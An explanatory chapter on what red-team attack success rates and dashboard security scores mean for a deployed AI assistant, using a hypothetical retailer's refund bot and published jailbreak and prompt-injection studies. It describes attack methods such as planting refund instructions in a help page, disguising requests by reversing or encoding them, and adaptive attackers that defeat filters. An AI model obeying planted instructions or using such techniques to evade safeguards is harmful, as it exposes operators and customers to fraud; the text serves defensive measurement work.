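# What a single red-team security score can and cannot tell the operator of a deployed AI model

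## From attack attempts to a number on a dashboard

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs attack an AI system to make it misbehave, and record the outcomes. Computer security teams used the term "red teaming" earlier, for staged break-ins to networks and servers. Microsoft, which offers an automated tool called the AI Red Teaming Agent, uses the term in AI to mean simulating a hostile user, who might try to cause security failures or get harmful content.

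This section concerns chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Few organisations offer their customers a bare model. Most add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation) and filters, connect the model to documents it can search and tools it can operate, and choose settings such as how random the wording is. The deployed system is the model together with all of these parts, and a change to any of them can change the response to an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore write the response as a function of the prompt and the system's configuration.

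Red teams have traditionally described in words which weaknesses they found and how they found them. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming increasingly produces numbers, and that people use them to support large claims, such as that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. A manager who never reads the transcripts may see only the number on a dashboard.

### The basic terms

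A jailbreak is an attack in which the user types an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model obeys them. The user may be an innocent customer. An operator needs to distinguish the two because they require different defences. For example, a filter on what users type won't catch instructions hidden in a supplier's PDF.

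Organizations use these terms differently. An earlier edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, put jailbreaking under "direct" prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification. The newer edition, NIST (2025), covers direct and indirect prompt injection and also "misuse violations", according to a summary by the OECD. Microsoft uses "indirect jailbreak" for prompt injection that arrives in a tool's output. Anyone reading a category label on a dashboard therefore has to look up which attack it covers.

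An attack goal is one forbidden outcome that a tester tries to bring about, such as making an assistant reveal another customer's address. An attempt is one try at that goal, and testers often make several because the model's wording is partly random and they can rephrase the prompt. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as a function that takes the prompt and response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A judge can be as simple as a program that searches the response for certain strings, or it can be a second language model with grading instructions.

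The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge marks as successful. These shares can differ widely. If a tester tries one goal five times and succeeds only on the fourth try, the ASR is 20% over attempts and 100% over goals. The pass rate, which is one minus the ASR, has the same ambiguity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the meaning of "attack success rate" differs between studies and even within a single study, so a reader can't tell from the term alone what was counted.

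### One attack, followed to the tile

A hypothetical retailer runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant consists of a model hosted by an outside company, a system prompt, searchable help pages, and a tool that issues refunds. One attack goal is to obtain an unauthorised refund through injected text.

A tester can make an attempt by planting a sentence in a help page saying that certain orders qualify for an immediate refund without checks, then asking the assistant, as a customer would, how returns work. In an automated test, software writes the attacks. The safety assessment in Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* first generates several prompts for each category of harm, varied by region, demographic and writing style. It then puts each prompt through a series of increasingly aggressive attack strategies. Microsoft starts with seed prompts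 and disguises them, for example by reversing the characters, encoding them or shifting them into the past tense. In its example, the model refuses a plain question about how to loot a bank but may answer when the characters are reversed.

The assistant now retrieves the help page, replies, and either calls the refund tool or doesn't. The test software has to store all of this. When the attack's goal is a refund, the reply alone is poor evidence, because the assistant can say it issued a refund when it didn't, or issue one without mentioning it. The *Overview Dashboard*, the results page in Dreadnode's commercial red-teaming software, keeps the most successful attack prompt for each finding with its response, so a reader who doubts a count can check the evidence.

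A judge then rules on each attempt, and judges make mistakes. Microsoft, which uses generative models as judges, warns of false positives and recommends that people review results before acting on them. Dreadnode lets a human reviewer overrule the judge, and the dashboard then recalculates every figure that depended on the verdict. The displayed score can therefore change even though nobody has attacked the system again or altered it.

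The retailer's team makes five attempts at each goal and counts the goal as broken if any attempt succeeds. The result therefore doesn't show whether one attempt succeeded or all five did. Other teams count different units. Dreadnode displays separate totals for goals, attack runs and individual trials, while the security company Netskope reports "total cases", where each case is one attack prompt.

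Next the software combines the counts. The retailer uses about the simplest rule there is:

- ASR over goals = broken goals ÷ tested goals
- security score = 100 × (1 − ASR over goals)

Vendors also use rules with weights or severity levels. Chouldechova and colleagues call this step aggregation and say it determines which quantity the final number estimates. Two teams with identical transcripts and verdicts can therefore publish different scores without either making an arithmetic error.

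Finally, the dashboard compares the score with a threshold and colours the status tile. Someone in the organisation chose that threshold, perhaps before anyone had thought about refunds; it is not a result of the test. A score of 94 is green if the threshold is 90 and amber if it is 95.

### Score and status

A score measures how well the system did, while an evaluation status records whether a test took place and whether its result met the required level. Dashboards often show the two side by side or combine them in one tile, and readers then confuse them.

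"Completed" is the easiest status to misread. In Dreadnode's software, an assessment (one red-teaming campaign) has its own lifecycle status, which starts at "created" and which a user can set to "completed" with a typed command. This status tracks only the progress of the work, so an assessment can be "completed" even if every attack succeeded.

"Passed" carries more information, since it requires both a result and a threshold, but it doesn't show the margin. With a threshold of 90, systems that score 90.2 and 99.8 both pass. The status also depends on where the threshold is set, so if a team lowers it from 95 to 90, the retailer's assistant moves from failed to passed with no change in its behaviour.

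A score is hard to interpret without information about the test that produced it. Netskope defines a test as a collection of attacks carried out at a single point in time, and the dashboard in the security vendor Mend's *Red Teaming Dashboards* shows the time of the latest scan and the number of test runs with the overall score. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a 94 describes this morning's assistant or last spring's. The score alone also cannot distinguish a strong defence from a broken test. Netskope separately counts errors, which are cases in which its software could not send the attack prompt to the target. If every case ended that way, no attacks would succeed, and a careless formula would produce a perfect score.

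### Similar labels, different measurements

Some numbers with "AI" and "security" in their names do not come from attacks on a model at all. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, shows customers of its AI Control Tower product an "AI asset security score". ServiceNow's *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* describes it as a measure of health in terms of three things:

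- access issues, where an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may be unable to finish its work because of a problem with its access;
- privileged agents, which hold elevated permissions such as those of an administrator;
- dormant systems, which have not been active for over 90 days.

The score is the average over the AI assets the customer manages in the product. The customer can mute an asset to exclude it from the calculation, for instance when fixing the problem would be risky.

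These are worth monitoring, because a hijacked agent does less damage if it has fewer permissions, and an intruder can exploit a forgotten agent whose credentials still work. But they describe how an organisation manages its inventory of agents. Retiring an unused agent should improve such a score, while a new jailbreak that worked against every model in the company would not change any of the three ingredients.

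One part of the score comes closer to measuring what models do. It covers guardrails, which are rules about what a model may take in or put out. ServiceNow's *Data sharing, Data overflow processing, and Security & privacy in AI Control Tower* describes a "score weight" setting that lets customers reweight or remove the guardrail categories in the score. But the guardrail charts on the same dashboard count suspected incidents in the agents' ordinary work, so a low count may only mean that no one tried an attack. For some charts, the customer also chooses what percentage of transactions the software examines.

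ServiceNow also renamed the score and changed its formula to an average across all AI assets, according to the March 2026 edition of its *AI Control Tower release notes*. A trend line that spans that release would therefore combine two different quantities.

ServiceNow separates red-team results from configuration faults. Its *Exploring AI Security Exposure Management* (June 2026) calls the red-team results "AI validation findings" and says they come from other companies' automated attack tools. Configuration faults are listed as "AI posture findings". ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (September 2026) give the two kinds separate subtabs. They also explain that access issues no longer appear on an AI model's security tab, because they derive from an agent's identity and permissions and so do not apply to models. ServiceNow tells users not to rely solely on the asset score, but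 there is a risk of confusion when somebody copies that score onto a slide headed "AI security".

Other ratings combine attack results with different kinds of evidence. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) presents a scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that rates models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The scheme uses both automated red teaming and open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources). Two models that resist attacks equally well could therefore still receive different ratings because one has a better reputation.

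### The retailer's 94

The retailer's number does come from attacks. Its team tested the assistant on 500 attack goals with five attempts at each, 2,500 attempts in all. These are the results, invented like the retailer itself:

| Type of attack goal | Goals tested | Goals broken | ASR over goals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful content | 250 | 5 | 2.0% |
| Off-policy answers | 100 | 8 | 8.0% |
| System-prompt disclosure | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
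| Customer-data disclosure | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Unauthorised refunds through injected text | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| All goals | 500 | 30 | 6.0% |

Off-policy answers are replies that contradict the retailer's own rules, such as a promise of a discount that does not exist. System-prompt disclosure means the assistant reveals its standing instructions. With 30 of 500 goals broken, the ASR over goals is 0.06, so the tile shows a score of 100 × (1 − 0.06) = 94 out of 100. The ASR over attempts can't be calculated from the table, because that requires the 2,500 separate verdicts.

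Chouldechova and colleagues would call "30 of these 500 goals broke" a descriptive statement. It describes what one judge concluded about one set of attacks on one configuration. They compare such figures with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are beyond dispute as a description of the people in the trial. To call the new treatment superior, a doctor has to infer how it would work for patients who were never in the trial, and also judge that three-year survival is the right measure, even though it leaves out side effects and cost.

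The assistant's operator is in a similar position. She has to decide whether a green dashboard tile showing 94 justifies letting the assistant keep issuing refunds without a person approving each one. The tile has no separate score for refunds, and the people who will try to cheat the assistant next month took no part in the test.

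## Choosing what to test and which attackers to test against

The retailer's operator will use the score of 94 for one decision, about refunds, but other people will use it too. The purchasing team may cite it when choosing the next model, developers will check it after every change to the assistant, and someone will eventually show it to the board. Each use calls for a different test, so the team should decide how the score will be used before paying for the testing.

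### Four decisions

To choose a model, a buyer has to test all the candidates with the same goals, attackers and judge. The differences between their scores matter more than any single score. The goals can be broad, because the buyer may not yet know what the application will do. Once a prototype exists, it makes sense to test the finalists inside it.

To approve a release, a company needs an absolute result for one system. The team has to attack the version customers will use, with its real filters, tools and permissions, and the attackers should be at least as capable as those it expects after launch. Most of the effort should go into testing for outcomes the company can't accept. For the retailer, these are unauthorised refunds and leaks of customer data, which account for only 70 of its 500 goals.

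A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. To find one, developers run the same test before and after the change, so the test must take little effort to repeat. If the attackers improve between the two runs and the score falls, developers can't tell whether the assistant got worse or the attackers got better.

A board decides how much risk to accept and where to spend money, so it needs results grouped by harm to the business, a plain statement of how strong the attackers were, and a list of untested systems. Directors can't use an average over 500 attack goals, half of them about harmful content, to judge whether a stranger can take money from the company.

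### What a threat model specifies

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they are able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic version for jailbreaking, with three parts:

- success criteria, *s*: a rule that returns 1 if a response to a harmful request counts as undesirable behaviour, and 0 if it does not;
- a goal distribution, *D*: the harmful requests that are of interest, and how likely each one is;
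- conditions, *C*: the constraints, resources and information under which the attackers work.

Together these define the attack success probability α, the chance that an attacker working under *C* achieves a goal drawn at random from *D*, as judged by *s*. α also depends on how the testers treat repeated attempts at one goal. The ASR from a real test is an estimate of α, so comparing two ASRs is meaningful only if the two α's are worth comparing and each test estimates its own α well.

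The success criteria are an ideal, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke company policy, and the judge only approximates them. The criteria need to be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success, which is a precise rule unrelated to safety. The retailer could count a refund attack as successful when the payment system records a refund that the returns policy does not allow, whatever the assistant claims in its reply.

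Poorly chosen goals can spoil a test before any attack takes place. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak evaluation by Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 categories. Even undisguised, the prompts "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. But some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on such prompts partly measures how willing a model is to answer ordinary questions.

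The mix of goals and attacks also affects the score. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injection attacks on compliance documents that language models generate, reports a mean attack success rate of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. But four types of attack succeeded 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the time, so others must have succeeded far more often. A tester who had used only those four would have thought the model nearly immune.

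The retailer's score is just as sensitive to the mix. If the team had tested 100 refund goals instead of 20, and 400 others instead of 480, and attacks on each group had succeeded at the same rate as before, the same assistant would have scored about 88 instead of 94. Averaging over any mix of goals is also a problem, because fraudsters don't pick goals at random and will try refunds if they learn that refund attacks work 40% of the time.

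The test conditions are the part most likely to be missing from a dashboard. OpenAI published unusually explicit ones for GPT-Red, a language model it trained to attack other models. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the latest user message and the content it is about to alter. It can query the target a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the target did in response. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules.

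Test conditions can be easier for attackers than reality in one respect and harder in another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in indirect prompt injection run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers would have to find out for themselves. But participants had only one turn to manipulate the agent, so they couldn't build up an attack over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks only.

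For the retailer, the most important condition is who can write to the help pages. If only employees can edit them, the refund attacks would come from a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's password. If the pages also show customer comments, anyone with a web browser could attempt the attacks. The ASR over the 20 refund goals is 40% in both cases, but the second case is far more urgent.

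### A model's public score and the deployed system

Most public scores measure a model alone, without added safeguards such as content filters. Microsoft publishes model leaderboards for customers of its Foundry platform and uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, as a proxy for a model's safety. The requests cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright, misinformation and harassment. Microsoft sends the requests unaltered, uses no attack strategy, turns its content filters off, and calls the result an attack success rate.

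This design is reasonable for comparing models, since a shared filter could hide the differences between them. But the attacker it represents asks for something harmful without disguising the request. HarmBench also includes no attack goals involving this retailer's refunds, discounts or customer records. Microsoft itself warns that no single open-source benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that these benchmarks' limits can lead to overestimates or underestimates.

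Some model developers say the same about their own tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, reports that Beam scored 64.6% for refusing 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-best result among 13 models. It adds that performance in a single turn does not establish robustness to adaptive attacks over several turns.

A deployed system can be safer than the model alone, because filters catch some attacks and narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains. It can also be less safe, because every tool and every source of outside text gives attackers another way in, and a test of the model alone does not cover these.

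Changing one part of an application, such as the model, can strongly affect its score. In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025), a Microsoft developer, scanned a sample shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor-equipment store. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looked up relevant records and gave them to the model along with the question. Fox changed only the model. The attack success rate (ASR) over attempts was 0% with gpt-4o-mini, 2% with llama3.1:8b and 12.5% with hermes3:3b.

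The setups differed as well as the models. Microsoft hosted gpt-4o-mini behind a content filter, which caught many of the attacks, while Fox ran the other two through Ollama, a program for running models locally. Fox expected gpt-4o-mini to score 0% without the filter too, but did not test this. The samples were also small. The 12.5% was seven successes in 56 attempts, five of them in the self-harm category. The models were small or inexpensive and dated from August 2025 or earlier, so the figures illustrate the effect but are not evidence about current products.

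Fox's scan covered hate and unfairness, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It did not test instructions planted in the product database, so the 0% is no evidence about prompt injection, even for this application.

The security company F5, which acquired the testing firm CalypsoAI, publishes one score for models and another for whole systems attacked by autonomous agents. According to F5's *LLM Evaluation* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 did well on the model score but failed against the agents' more sophisticated and persistent attacks. F5 recommends using the model score to choose a model and the system score to validate a deployment. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The post gives no figures for Qwen3, and F5 sells this kind of testing. The two scores also differ in both target and attacker, so the gap between Qwen3's results may come mostly from stronger attackers.

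Gray Swan's competition offers better evidence that a model's vulnerability depends on what it is connected to. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.9% of attempts when it used ordinary software tools, but in 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Across all models, however, attacks succeeded more often in tool use (4.8%) than in computer use (3.1%) or coding (2.5%). A buyer who knew only Gemini's overall rate of 8.5% would have underestimated the risk of letting it operate a computer.

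### Replayed libraries, automated attackers and people

The cheapest way to attack a system is to replay a library of known attacks. Once someone has collected the attacks, each run costs little more than generating and judging the target's replies, and software can repeat the run after every change to the system. Replaying can only expose weaknesses to attacks that somebody already knows.

An automated adaptive attacker is a program, usually built around a language model, that reads the target's response and revises its next attack. It needs many queries for each goal, and its cost varies enormously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave one such program, which they call a search attack, up to 800 queries per scenario. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.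 A small company could afford that many queries. At the other extreme, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and they describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

A product labelled "adaptive" may still be a weak attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) could reproduce almost no published adaptive attackers, because most research teams withhold their code or models for fear of misuse. The one open tool they could run succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against a Google model behind its normal defences. Their own program succeeded in 6 of the 80, using only 25 queries per scenario.

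People think of attacks that aren't in any library, whereas Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search program produced. However, Fox points out that most companies can't afford to have experts attack every application again each time a model or prompt changes.

Competitions spread the work of finding attacks across many people, at a low prize cost per attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's agent competition of March and April 2025, which offered $171,800 in prizes and produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, or under $3 each. The later indirect injection competition paid $40,000 for 8,648 successful attacks, or under $5 each. These figures exclude the platform, model usage, judging and the unpaid hours of participants who won nothing. They also depend on sponsors who can attract hundreds of participants,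 which a single retailer can't expect to do.

Whether human attackers outperform an automated attack depends on whether the humans are counted as a group or individually. Nasr and colleagues compared their competition's participants with an automated search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. But this compares up to about 500 people per scenario with a single run of the search attack. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attack outperformed the other two.

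By 2026 automated attackers had overtaken humans, at least in OpenAI's own tests. On scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack per scenario.

Success rates from human competitions are also hard to compare, because nobody controls who takes part or how much effort they make. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter protected it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More plausibly, different people took part, or the same people had learned something in between.

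### How far static results overstate security

A static test uses attacks that do not change in response to the target. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the original papers had reported ASRs close to zero for most of them. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they reached an ASR above 90% in most cases. One defence, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request they tried from HarmBench, the collection that Microsoft's leaderboards use without an attack strategy.

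Their clearest comparison uses AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent carries out office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have altered. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) across scenarios for two models, alone and with seven defences. "Static" is one fixed attack template included with AgentDojo, and "search" is the automated adaptive attacker, which can make up to 800 queries.

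| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

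Spotlighting marks off part of the text so the model can separate instructions from data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. The other four are filters that try to recognise attacks.

With GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave a perfect result in all eight configurations, so it could not distinguish a configuration that the adaptive attacker broke in 47% of scenarios from one that it broke in 81%. With Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both blocked every static attack, but the search attack got past PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and MELON in 89%. PIGuard's figure looks better partly because the filter also interfered with ordinary work, reducing the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

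The table does not prove that every static score is worthless. A single template is about the weakest static test possible, and a library of thousands of varied attacks would probably have found more. The adaptive attackers also had help that an outsider might not get, such as a filter's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack would almost always have failed there. Such designs suit only some tasks but may offer real protection for those.

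A static test can also give a very bad score. In the 2025 agent competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored it with several AI companies and coordinated the judging with its American counterpart. Participants broke every model on every behaviour they targeted. Attacks that a user typed directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks through outside text succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the type closest to the retailer's refunds, the success rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

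The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them, unchanged, against 19 models, including some that had not taken part, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, most models came close to 100%. These attacks were static, but they were new and came from people who had just beaten models of the same generation.

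The source of the attacks in a library can matter more than their number. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the later competition against 15 models. Only 44 of these attacks had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but they worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who replayed attacks collected from weak models against a strong one could report a perfect score while knowing very little about the strong model's defences.

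### The same model against stronger attackers

By late 2026, static tests and stored attacks from competitions had largely become too easy for the leading models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks from Gray Swan's arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

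Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios, each with one attack goal. In each scenario, the agent works through a task with a set of tools, and the attacker can alter the last tool result the agent reads. The attacking program ran 16 copies of a language model, which shared notes and their best attempts, for at most 320 tries per scenario. The researchers then changed only the language model inside the program. The table gives the pass rate over scenarios, so 100% means no attack worked.

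| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
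| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A company that tested Argon with any of the three weaker attackers could have reported a score of 100. The same model scores 66 in the same scenarios against the strongest attacker with the full number of tries. All of these tests were adaptive, so a reader who is told that a test was adaptive also needs to know which model did the attacking and how many tries it had.

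The score also depends on what the attacker can see. Argon's pass rate fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read Argon's private reasoning as well as its actions. An operator who shows a model's reasoning to users may therefore be helping attackers.

These numbers don't predict how often fraud would succeed. The goals were random, mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model obeys planted instructions, separately from whether it can recognise a harmful action. A model that obeys a harmless planted instruction might still refuse to send money to a stranger. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google places around its models, so the table shows how the models perform without them.

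Their comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios did leave Google's defences on, and the program broke only 6. The defences may explain the difference, but so may the scenarios, the attacking model and the number of tries, which also changed. A stronger target is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini 3.6 Flash was the weakest Gemini model in the table.

### What cheap static tests still catch

There is still a good case for keeping static tests, because many attackers are unskilled and will paste in something they found online. If a stored attack works on the deployed assistant and the judge scored it correctly, the weakness is real, however old or simple the attack is. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that filters are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers, even though determined ones get through. A pass is harder to interpret, because a system that resists every stored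 attack may still fail against the first person who changes one.

Static tests can also rank models in roughly the same order as live attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the stored attacks, success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, and the order broadly matched the live competition. The Claude models were the most resistant, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the worst by a wide margin in the competition but close to several others in the replay. A good library of stored attacks may be enough for drawing up a shortlist, but it is less reliable for measuring how far apart two models are.

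Stored attacks are most useful for checking for regressions. The same attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time, so anyone moving from one to the other would have had a quick sign that the change helped. The success rate also differed between settings of the same model. It was 30% for Kimi K2 when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't. A change in the result of one attack means little, because attacks often fail when repeated on the model they originally broke. Developers should look for a shift across many attacks, or repeat the ones whose results changed.

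A library loses this value if developers train or tune the system on it. The system then learns to block the stored attacks, and the score rises even if nothing else has improved. Wallace and colleagues note that models quickly overfit to attack patterns in limited data and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The organisers of both Gray Swan competitions kept most of their successful attacks private, and those of the first said this was to prevent such overfitting. The retailer can likewise withhold part of its library from the people who fix the assistant.

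The retailer's developers could replay a library of attacks against the complete assistant after every change. Before a release, the retailer could reserve more expensive testing for refunds and customer data, using a strong automated attacker and a few skilled people who know how the refund tool works. The operator's immediate question can be answered without this testing, because attacks have already achieved 8 of the 20 refund goals and stronger attackers could only add to that number. The team will need stronger attackers once it has repaired the assistant and wants to claim that refunds are safe without human approval.

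## Counting success: attempts, effort and severity

The retailer's score of 94 is based on the number of broken goals. Other scores calculated from the same 2,500 attempts are equally correct, and choosing between them takes some arithmetic and an idea of how often a real attacker could try.

### Three rates from one test

Suppose 60 of the retailer's 2,500 attempts succeeded, all of them on the 30 goals that broke. The team could report the ASR over attempts or either of two rates over goals:

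- the ASR over goals with one try, which is the share of goals an attacker achieves by trying each goal once;
- the ASR over goals with *k* tries, which is the share of goals an attacker achieves at least once in *k* tries.

The ASR over attempts is 60 ÷ 2,500 = 2.4%, which gives a score of 97.6. The ASR over goals with five tries is 30 ÷ 500 = 6%, which gives the familiar 94. Someone could therefore raise the displayed score by switching from the second measure to the first, without changing the assistant.

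The one-try rate is also about 2.4% here, because every goal received the same number of attempts. If the team picks one of the five attempts at each goal at random, it should expect 12 successes in 500. The two rates differ when some goals get more attempts than others, which happens whenever testers stop at the first success. Suppose two of the five attempts at each broken goal would succeed, in random order. The first success then comes on the second attempt on average, so testers who stop at the first success make about 60 attempts at the 30 broken goals and 2,350 at the rest. Their 30 successes in 2,410 attempts give an ASR of 1.2% and a score of 98.8.

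The team can also use a complete log to calculate the success rates for two, three or four attempts. There are ten ways to pick two attempts out of five. If two of the five succeeded, three of those ten pairs contain only failures, so two attempts would have included at least one success 70% of the time. Across all 500 goals, that gives a rate of 0.7 × 6% = 4.2%. The same calculation gives 5.4% for three attempts and 6% for four. The team couldn't have calculated these rates if it had stored only the final score.

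The one-try rate is the relevant measure when an attacker gets a single chance at each of many victims. If someone emails a malicious instruction to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, and each assistant has a 2.4% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect 240 successes. The rate for *k* tries is more relevant when an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. The retailer faces something close to this, since a sentence planted in a help page stays there until somebody removes it, and every later question about returns is another try.

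### How repeated tries add up

Let *p* be the probability that one try at a particular goal succeeds. The try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 25 tries | 100 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
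| 1% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 72.3% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when the attacker sends the same prompt in a new conversation each time and the model's wording is partly random. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts. An operator who suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests reduces the number of attempts, *k*, which can matter as much as lowering the chance that each attempt succeeds, *p*.

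The table also shows why five failed attempts are weak evidence that a goal can't be broken. A goal with a 5% chance of breaking on each attempt will stay unbroken after five attempts 77% of the time. Some of the retailer's 470 unbroken goals could well break with more attempts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how repeating attacks affected their success against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The attacks used text the agent read to try to make it carry out five malicious tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by CAISI in January 2025, reports that the average success rate across the five tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% when each attack was tried 25 times.

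### Averaging before applying the formula

Applying the formula to a published one-try rate usually overestimates how often a persistent attacker would succeed. For the retailer, with a rate of 2.4% and five tries, the formula gives 1 − 0.976^5 = 11.4%, or 57 broken goals, but only 30 broke.

The error comes from treating all goals as equally hard. If nine of ten goals are impossible and an attacker achieves the tenth on half of tries, the average chance per try is 5%, which the formula turns into 40% over ten tries. The true rate is about 10%, because only the tenth goal can be achieved and ten tries will almost certainly achieve it. Extra tries add less and less once a goal is likely to be achieved anyway. The chance of success over *k* tries is therefore a concave function of the chance per try, so the formula can overstate the true rate but never understate it. As *k* grows, the ASR approaches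 the share of goals that can be achieved at all, which may be far below 100%.

The right order is to apply the formula to each goal and then average:

ASR with *k* tries = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

Here *n* is the number of goals and *p*ᵢ is the chance of success per attempt for goal *i*. Even this formula works poorly with few attempts, because if all five attempts at a goal fail, its estimated *p*ᵢ is zero. A team that wants to know what 50 attempts would achieve should make 50 attempts, at least for its most important goals.

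Published results show how large the error can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the 4.7%, the formula would have predicted 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. For CAISI's five tasks, it would have predicted nearly 100% after 25 attempts from the initial 57%, but the observed rate was 80%.

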